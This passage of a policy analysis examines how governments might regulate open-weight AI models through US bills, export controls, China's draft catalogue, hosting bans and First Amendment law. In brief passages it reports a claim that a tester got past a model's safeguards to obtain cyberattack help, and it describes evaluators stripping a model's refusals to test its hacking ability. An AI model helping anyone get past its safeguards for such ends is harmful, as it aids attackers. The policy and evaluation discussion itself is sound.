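The release of gpt-oss is a partial answer to this criticism, since OpenAI published the model after testing a version it had deliberately made dangerous. Weaker models would be exempt from Amodei's tests, and filtering the training data might let a strong general model pass the biology tests. The criticism is stronger for hacking, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A strict limit on hacking ability could therefore block the release of the best open programming models for as long as defences remained weak. This would in practice ban those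 models, though because of their measured danger rather than their openness.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republicans and two Democrats among its sponsors. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it, so a model trained with as little compute as DeepSeek-V3, about 3% of the threshold, would stay outside the law however dangerous it was.

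All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to review its risk management at least every six months. Because a developer must meet both figures to move up a level, an open-weight start-up that had spent billions of dollars but earned little from a free model would have only the lightest duties.

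The bill lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a developer that had sold access to the model for months would have to publish a new report when it released the weights. This is a good rule because releasing the weights changes what other people can do with the model, even though the model stays the same.

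No developer would need permission to release a model, but the commerce secretary could stop a release with an emergency order if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has several steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
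3. The secretary can then issue a final order lasting 90 days, supported by written findings, which the developer can challenge in a federal court in Washington.
4. The secretary can renew the order for 90 days at a time, but needs new findings each time.

The first two orders could last at most 135 days, or about four and a half months, which is near the short end of AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. Anyone who broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could face up to ten years in prison.

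An order would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was modifying them alone. An order against an open model therefore has to come before publication to be effective, and the bill does little to ensure that the government hears about a release in time. The developer may publish its report at the same time as the weights. The largest developers' verifiers would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but smaller developers would have no verifier.

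The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It would bar officials from using export controls for that purpose, as they apparently did with Anthropic's models in June.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-led the original bill, has since revised it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have overridden state rules on reporting and auditing catastrophic risk. The new version still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by 4 December, though he and Trahan were still talking.

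### The rival bills and the stalled Senate talks

Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards, and would let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models continue to trail closed ones by the same interval, they would by then be well ahead of today's best closed models.

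An approval rule like the MONITOR Act's suits open weights better than an emergency order like the FRONTIER Act's. The MONITOR Act keeps the weights private until someone has examined them, so a slow or distracted agency would only delay a release, while under the FRONTIER Act it would fail to block the release before the weights were public. However, an approval rule would make developers of harmless models wait too.

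Senator Mark Warner's bill, introduced in July, would require developers to give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before bringing it to market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. An open developer would lose little by complying because it plans to publish the weights anyway, while a closed developer would be handing over its most valuable secret. But the penalty could be harsher for the open developer. Fines start at $100,000 a day for as long as the model remains available, and a developer that had published weights without telling the NSA could not make them unavailable again.

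In the Senate, leading Republicans and Democrats spent September negotiating a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the government would also gain the power to block unsafe models, and that companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. Neither report mentions a separate rule for open weights. The duty would presumably cover an open developer's decision to publish a model's weights, because that is the last point at which the developer can take precautions.

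By the end of September the talks had stopped. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the government to do the testing itself. In the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she argues that the national laboratories and experts in cyber, biological and nuclear security should take the lead. They know things about weapons that a private evaluator may not. Cantwell would test the most powerful models and has not distinguished open from closed ones. Her approach may carry more weight after January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

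| Proposal | Who examines the model or developer | Power to stop a release | Effect on open weights | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Emergency order | In the July text, publishing weights can require a fresh report | July version in a House committee; revised version from Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval needed before release | Weights stay private until approval | Introduced in the Senate |
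| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block | Tests come before publication | Discussion draft in the House |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | NSA | Daily fines for failing to give access | Weights go to the NSA 21 days early | Introduced in the Senate |
| Senate duty of care | Commerce secretary could demand proof of precautions | Under discussion, with court challenge | No separate rule reported | Stalled, with no agreed text |

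### Voluntary testing in the meantime

Until one of these bills passes, federal testing depends on agreements with companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share unreleased models with CAISI for tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). Leading laboratories had made further voluntary transparency commitments by mid-September. In a letter to the Senate that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called these commitments a step forward but warned that they go only as far as the companies allow. Such agreements also do not cover publishers of open weights that have not joined them.

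The government's requests have sometimes been hard for closed developers to refuse. The administration restricted Anthropic's models in June and also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the August framework in similar terms. By December, a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

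The August framework left out open models, so this pressure has fallen mainly on closed ones. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Schiff, argues that such unpredictable intervention gives customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. That argument also supports a published rule that covers both open and closed models.

### Two ways to bring open models in

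Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that a developer's duty to reduce risk should not depend on its business decision to publish weights. He attributes the August exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. He thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban on open models but "overshot its mark" by also winning them an exemption from safety review.

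MacCarthy answers the objection that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards by arguing that the ordinary use of open models carries foreseeable risks too. This matters because most companies that download a model do not want to strip its safeguards and would benefit if a review made it less likely to misbehave. MacCarthy's example of deliberate misuse is weaker. A researcher asked a Chinese model with its refusals removed how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This shows that the refusals were gone, but not that the answer was correct or went beyond what the researcher could have found elsewhere.

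MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States. He adds that exempting open models gives up bargaining power, because the requirement would give Chinese developers that want American users a reason to support common safety rules.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) starts from the opposite concern, that American laboratories publish too little. Those laboratories want Congress to create an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against theft and distillation without facing charges of collusion. The institute proposes limiting this protection to laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. Developers could then plan around American releases instead of turning to Qwen or DeepSeek.

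This safe harbour would give laboratories a reason to publish, with publication triggered when a model passes a test, but it would not protect open developers from lawsuits over misuse. The older models that laboratories now keep closed would be good candidates, since open rivals have often caught up with them and their release would add little risk. But a company that fears distillation might be content for its model to fail, because it could then keep the weights private without losing the antitrust protection. The evaluators would need to be independent enough to resist pressure to pass or fail a model, and the law would have to specify what a laboratory owes the public if its models keep failing.

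### A model that fails on cyber risk

Suppose an American start-up plans to publish a model that is excellent at programming and submits it for testing. The evaluators train away its refusals and give it ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. The hypothetical law allows two successes, but the model succeeds six times.

The agency should first check whether the result could be due to chance. If the model's true success rate were 20%, it would succeed six or more times out of ten in only about 0.6% of tests, so another run would be unlikely to bring the model under the limit. Three successes would be much weaker evidence, because a model with a 20% success rate gets three or more about a third of the time. A law with a fixed limit should require more attempts when the result is close.

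Delay makes sense if the attacks depend on particular, fixable flaws. The evaluators could report the flaws to the software's maintainers, wait two months for users to install the updates, and test again. If the model then succeeds only once or twice, the start-up can publish. If it finds other flaws, waiting longer will achieve little unless defences improve generally.

Restricted access would let the start-up earn money in the meantime. It could offer the model through an API with filters and give the weights to a few security teams under contract. Those teams would get the kind of help that Hugging Face needed in July, but any of them could leak the weights. A small company also may not have enough chips to serve customers itself. Unlike a large developer, it would probably need to partner with a cloud company.

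Retraining would change the model itself, but it may not reduce the hacking skill enough. Moonshot's filtering lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score by only about a tenth. The same proportional reduction would take the start-up's model from six successes to between five and six, still far above the limit. Removing more of the hacking skill might bring the model under the limit but could ruin the programming ability that customers want. The evaluators would also have to try to restore the lost hacking skill before passing the new version.

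If none of this works, the remaining option is to refuse release. A refusal need not be permanent, because defences improve and a model that is dangerous this year may be fairly harmless in three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding, so the burden is on the government. Under a licence like the MONITOR Act's, the developer would have to show that the model had become safe enough. Putting the burden on the developer is safer for a model that could help attackers this much and whose release is irreversible.

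If a model failed a pre-release test, a sensible law would immediately allow restricted access and require delay or retraining, depending on why the model failed. It would refuse release only if a new test showed that neither had worked.

### Who pays and who sets the pass mark

At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, and with chips working as efficiently as Meta's did for Llama 3.1 405B, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $160 million to $325 million. A thorough testing programme costing $5 million, a generous figure chosen for illustration, would add 1.5% to 3%, which a company able to pay for such a run can afford. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million, the same programme would nearly double that cost. If legislators lower the threshold to cover efficient models, they should also let a public agency do the testing at no charge.

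The agency would need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release but not let it block any, and would let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. The requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. If the agency misses a deadline for a closed model, it can correct the problem later. For an open release, the weights should stay private until the evaluation is complete, and the developer should have a right to go to court if the agency takes unreasonably long.

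Deciding how safe a model must be to pass is harder than paying for the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories want the government to set binding standards, because they think companies should not write their own rules. The July text of the FRONTIER Act takes a middle course, setting a general test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk but letting each private verifier propose its own methods for judging this, subject to the Commerce Department's approval. Developers choose their verifier, so they may look for a lenient one. The department can revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be unsafe, but the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

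Weighing benefits against risks could favor releasing open models, since hospitals, researchers and small firms all gain from them. But both the benefits and the risks have to be forecast, and examples of the benefits are much easier to find.

The bill is clearer about one part of the baseline. Information does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore defend a release by pointing to a textbook that contains the same information, but apparently not by pointing to another company's open model. This would keep developers from using each release to justify the next. However, the bill makes this rule less clear by covering only help with weapons "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that an existing open model has made such help public.

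### When a foreign developer does not submit

The FRONTIER Act covers any developer operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which seems to include a Chinese laboratory whose weights Americans can download. The government could fine the laboratory up to $1 million a day for missing reports, but it would struggle to collect the money from a company with no American assets.

Officials could test a model without waiting for a submission if the laboratory hosted it before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Testing a hosted model reveals a good deal about its abilities, but evaluators cannot retrain it, so they would have to guess how much more dangerous a modified version might be. If a laboratory published the weights on the day it first made the model available, officials would have no time to test it before release.

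A Chinese company with many American customers might well submit a model for testing to keep those customers, though it would probably be more willing to give it to an independent evaluator than to the NSA. A company that earns nothing in the United States has little reason to submit its model to either. If officials then tested that model themselves and it failed, American developers would have followed the rule while a more dangerous model circulated. Until testing is global, a national law can keep American developers from adding to the danger and let officials warn hospitals and software companies about foreign models, but it cannot stop a foreign laboratory from publishing one.

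## Bans, export controls and the right to publish

A government that wants to keep a dangerous model out of circulation can forbid developers to publish the weights, hosts to store or run them, businesses to use them, or anyone to export them. People on both sides call any of these a ban, although each restricts different people. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could carry it out. Both answers depend a good deal on which act the ban forbids.

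| Forbidden act | Who has to obey | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Developers with staff or assets in the country | Foreign developers, and anyone who already has a copy |
| Hosting them | Download sites and cloud companies that the country's courts can reach | Foreign hosts, file-sharing networks, people with their own machines |
| Using them in business | Companies, and often their suppliers | Criminals, most private users, companies abroad |
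| Exporting them | Anyone sending the weights out of the country | Users at home, foreign developers, people abroad who already have a copy |

Only a ban on publishing can prevent the first public copy. A ban on hosting makes later copies harder to get, regardless of who made the model. For example, an American order to Hugging Face could cover Moonshot's weights as well as Amazon's. A ban on business use is the easiest to enforce but does the least to stop attackers.

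A strict export ban on open weights would in effect ban publishing them openly. A file on a public website is available in every country at once, so a developer could comply only by checking each downloader's identity. According to an article in Just Security, such checks would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse.

### How American export law treats published weights

Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most commercial technology. A company needs a licence to export an item if the regulations control it for that destination, user or purpose.

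Published information is mostly outside these rules. Section 734.7 excludes unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restricting further distribution, for instance in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exception to the free-speech value of open access to information. The exception fits weights that anyone may download and pass on, but it might not cover weights that the developer gives only to approved people.

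The exception has limits. The department still requires notice of some published encryption code, and in 2020 it removed certain files for 3D-printing firearms from the exception, so posting them online does not exempt them. It could presumably try to remove model weights too, though it would have to defend the change in court.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the US export control list for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open weights, partly because export regulations already excluded published information and partly because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since foreign buyers could download an open model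 at least as good for free.

The exemption made very little difference at the time, because even Llama 3.1 405B was far below the threshold. But a company with a model above the threshold could apparently have posted the weights for the whole world without a licence, even though it would have needed one to send them to a single customer in Brazil.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Nothing replaced its entry for model weights, so when the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two closed models a year later, it had no export-control category that covered them.

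### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the department requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

BIS used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence from then on, without a public rulemaking. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The legal difficulty was to say what Anthropic had exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three candidates:

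- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect only foreign staff who work with them directly.
- The model's answers might count if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That could justify controlling certain answers, and would justify a blanket ban only if Anthropic's filters did not work.
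- Remote access to the running model is what the letter actually cut off, and it is the weakest case. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them that far.

The Harvard Law Review essay finds more problems. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can distill a model through ordinary access. The essay replies that people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from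 this kind of export.

The letter also cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it restricted foreign nationals from all countries. That mismatch looks hard to defend. The letter's other legal basis, a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology, is broader but still applies only to exports.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain what amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

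A customer sued on 23 June. Three days later the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House. The legal question remained unsettled. Chatham House criticises the order for shutting out allied governments and safety institutes. The European Union had secured access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

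Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, add that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that such an order locks out most of a laboratory's engineers. The conclusion is overstated, because the order did not apply to citizens or permanent residents, and many of the foreign-born staff must be one or the other. The order would still have kept some of the people who could fix the model from working on it.

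Export law would have been even weaker against an open release. If Anthropic had already published Fable's weights, they would have counted as published information, and the government could not have retrieved the copies by sending Anthropic a letter. A letter sent before publication might be more effective. In the 1990s the government treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export, and it could argue that posting controlled weights is also an export. Using export law this way would raise the most serious free-speech objection, because it would stop someone from publishing.

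A ban on using Chinese models, which officials considered in July 2026, would need powers over imports. These could come from Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which covers technology from foreign adversaries. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the order is a poor basis for the Anthropic letter because it was designed for imports, but that design suits a ban on Chinese models. The Commerce Department used the order in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. However, the emergency-powers statute behind the order forbids restrictions on "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that clause in 2020 to block measures against TikTok. A free file of weights is arguably closer to such materials than an antivirus subscription is.

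### What China's draft controls would reach

On 16 October 2026, China proposed controlling models through a list, as the Diffusion Rule did. The proposal, announced by the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026), would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Like American law, it excludes technology that is already public. The public could comment until 15 November.

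One part took effect at once and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the ministry, even if the export began before the announcement. This covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring its owner to foreign control. An open-weight licence appears to count as licensing abroad because it permits use everywhere.

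谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the catalogue would prohibit the export of 14 of its 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. Companies can apply for a licence to export a restricted technology, but not a prohibited one. For open-source AI releases, the ministry promises automatic licences, so that developers can publish almost as soon as they report a release.

| Kind of model or access | Treatment under the draft |
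|---|---|
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a restricted model | Licence needed, but automatic |
| Model trained on "core" state data | Export prohibited, whatever the model's size |
| Model trained on "important" data | Export restricted |
| Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad | Licence needed |
| Installing it on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, automatic in lower-risk cases |
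| Access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls on model technology |

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that exports of models with more than two trillion parameters are restricted. Kimi K3 exceeds this threshold with 2.8 trillion, but its weights are already public. A successor of the same size would need an automatic licence. Parameter count is easier to check than training compute, though a developer could avoid the restriction by limiting a model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

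The controls apply to open weights, but so far they mostly require developers to tell the government before a release. 凤凰网's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary that defends the policy, says DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, while the registration rule was in force.

The entries on hacking may matter more in future. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. On a narrow reading these entries cover only specialised tools, but they might also cover a general model that is very good at both tasks. The ministry says the scope is precise and limited, which favours the narrow reading for now. The entries are consistent with Webster's view in August that cyber threats to China's own interests were a more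 likely reason for a clampdown than fear of dissidents, whom the state already watches closely online.

Automatic licensing gives the Chinese government a checkpoint before publication, which the US government lacks. Chinese officials worried about a particular model could move its technology to the prohibited category or stop granting licences automatically. Neither step would affect copies already abroad.

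### Download sites and clouds as points of control

A government cannot force a foreign developer beyond its reach to keep weights private, so it must enforce a ban through the companies that distribute and run them. Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that attackers would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can apply to all of these companies. He quotes technology reporter Tony Peng's opposing view that weights spread around the world within minutes and a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

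A data centre with a 100-gigabit-per-second link could copy Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes in under four minutes, while a home connection of 100 megabits per second would need more than two and a half days. So Peng is right about large organisations, which can then pass copies on. Moonshot announced K3 eleven days before publishing it. An order to American hosts during those days would have kept the file off their sites from the start, although a Chinese site could still have offered it.

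Running the model is a better point of control than downloading it. Holding its 2.8 terabytes in memory takes at least 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Few criminals own that many, but at $2 to $4 per chip-hour they could rent them for $70 to $140 an hour. A cloud company that sells ready-made access to the model knows what it is running, but one that only rents out machines would usually have to inspect its customers' files to find out. Hosts would need methods that recognise lightly altered copies, because changing one weight changes a file's digital fingerprint. Smaller models with dangerous abilities would escape this check, since people can run them at home.

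MacCarthy compares a ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The second comparison is close because these images, like model weights, are files that are easy to copy. Hosts remove known images, the police prosecute people who keep them, and most people never come across any. MacCarthy expects a ban to push dangerous models into the same kind of underground market, which ordinary users and companies would avoid.

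How much a hosting ban helps depends on the harm. If thousands of people would use a model for fraud, a ban that deters 90% of them prevents most of the damage. If the danger is one skilled group building a weapon, that group will be among those the ban doesn't deter, and it needs only one copy. A hosting ban is therefore more useful against common crime than against rare catastrophes, although governments usually cite catastrophes to justify limits on open weights.

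Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a position between MacCarthy's and Peng's, arguing that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For open weights, the most promising chokepoint is the machines that run the largest models. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach facilities, companies and customers abroad, and proposes cooperating with China to address this.

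### Does restriction move the risk elsewhere?

A broader objection is that a restriction mainly moves the risk elsewhere. If American hosts cannot carry a model, users may go to hosts in countries with weaker rules and less interest in reporting misuse. According to a Tech Policy Press article on AI export controls, broad restrictions can lead companies to look for more lenient jurisdictions, weaken their incentive to comply, and leave governments knowing less about where models go.

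Graylin and Rosenwasser give figures to support the related fear that limits drive users to Chinese models. On the marketplace OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But most of that rise must have come before the June directive, when Americans could publish and sell models freely, so it is weak evidence of what a restriction does. OpenRouter's customers also choose to shop around among models, so they are more likely than most users to switch.

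The reply to the objection is that some risk moving is not the same as all of it moving. A simple way to write this is

harm prevented = H × (1 − s × q)

The harm that a restriction prevents depends on how many attackers switch to a substitute and how much harm they can do with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers would do $100 million of harm with the restricted model, and that 70% of them switch to a substitute with which they do half as much harm. The restriction then prevents $65 million of harm. If everyone switches to an equally good model, it prevents none.

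A restriction could even increase harm if it moved enough attackers from monitored American hosts to unmonitored foreign ones. An attacker who might have been caught on the American host could do more damage with the same model on the foreign one, and in that case q is above 1. This is a good argument against banning hosts from running a model whose weights are already widely available, but a poor one against withholding a model that has no equal, because q is low when attackers have no comparable model to switch to.

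### What courts have held about code

In the United States, any of these measures may face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts rarely uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content. They are more lenient when a law aims at something other than the message, such as noise or traffic, and burdens speech only as a side effect. They are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing systems that block speech before it is published.

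Three cases about computer code are the closest parallels to open weights. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him to get an export licence first. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a federal appeals court held that the code was expressive, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. They found the licensing rules an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not get a refusal reviewed in court. The decision does not bind other judges, because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules.

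Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website, but US export rules restricted this. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, even though it also makes a computer do something. The court added that what the code does can affect how far the government may regulate it, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

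*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the most useful of the three for a government. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech, yet it upheld an order forbidding Corley to post the program or knowingly link to copies elsewhere. The court applied the more lenient test because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not any idea it expressed.

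### Whether weights are like source code

Weights resemble source code in some respects. Researchers publish them to share scientific results, and others learn from them by studying what happens inside the network. Weights also make a computer do things, some of which are harmful.

Weights differ from source code mainly in that no person writes them or can read them. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. If a court agreed, *Bernstein* and *Junger* would help an open-weight developer much less, because both decisions relied on programmers reading one another's code.

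An article in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because they are models of expressive activity, and that restrictions on them should have to pass the strictest test. The article concedes that this is contestable. A file needn't be readable to be speech, since the First Amendment protects music recordings, which are also long strings of numbers. But weights are more like the program in *Corley* than like a recording, because a recording plays what a musician put into it, while a model produces a different answer for every request, and its developer never imagined most of those answers.

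A court could assume that weights are speech and still uphold a narrow limit, much as the court in *Corley* did. A rule that stops publication because a model can carry out cyberattacks targets what the file does. The government would still have to show that the danger is real and that the rule doesn't restrict much more than necessary. In comments to NTIA, the digital-rights group CDT (2024) warned that rules on open models may need tailoring to meet these constraints. A ban on all open weights above a compute threshold would be hard to defend because it would cover harmless models along with dangerous ones. A rule against models that had failed a good test would be much easier to defend. A ban on Chinese models for repeating Beijing's views on Taiwan would probably fail because it would target content.

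Chinese developers working abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive what those developers publish. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The court deferred more to Congress in January 2025, when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, accepting the government's concern about data collection.

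### A licence with speech protections

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that nobody can yet say whether weights are speech, but argues that legislators can act before courts decide if they build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. This is prudent, because a court could strike down a licensing system without those protections in the first lawsuit, perhaps while a dangerous model was awaiting approval.

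Older case law suggests what the protections might be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a state film licensing board to decide within a short, fixed period. To forbid a film, the board had to go to court itself and prove that the film was unprotected, and the court had to rule promptly. The judges in *Bernstein* applied the same standard to the encryption rules. A comparable law for weights would define the dangerous abilities in advance, give the agency a deadline, and require it to persuade a judge before permanently refusing a release.

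The June letter to Anthropic had almost none of these features. It was secret, did not specify which misuse the models enabled, and left the company to bring its own court challenge. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override to accompany any executive power to restrict models.

Speech protections have drawbacks. A thorough biological evaluation may take longer than a judge would allow a film censor. If approval followed automatically when the deadline passed, a developer could release dangerous weights before the agency had finished testing them, and nobody could recall them. The law could let the agency ask a court for more time by presenting specific test results that justify the delay. The government would also need a way to present classified evidence without revealing how to build the weapon it is worried about.

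### Ban, licence or liability

Each measure has a different balance between what American courts would probably accept and whom it would affect.

| Measure | Legal position in the US | Whom it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban on strong open weights | Weakest, because it covers harmless models too | American developers and hosts | Foreign developers and hosts, existing copies |
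| Licence before publication | Defensible with clear criteria, deadlines and court review | Developers that the country can punish, before the first copy is public | Foreign developers with nothing at stake in the country |
| Liability afterwards | Strongest, because nobody needs permission to publish | Developers with money, when a victim can prove the link | Anonymous modifiers, untraceable attacks, losses too large to pay |

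Free speech is not a complete defence to liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it meant to help criminals. An open-weight developer would not concede this, so a claim based on carelessness alone would be harder to win.

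A court may reject a restriction on publishing if it cannot stop others from releasing the same information. In 1979 a federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, an American magazine, not to print an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, a rare case of a court approving a prior restraint. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case. A refusal to license an American model would face the same legal risk. If a Chinese laboratory published an equally capable model while the case was in court, the government would have to explain what the restriction still protected.
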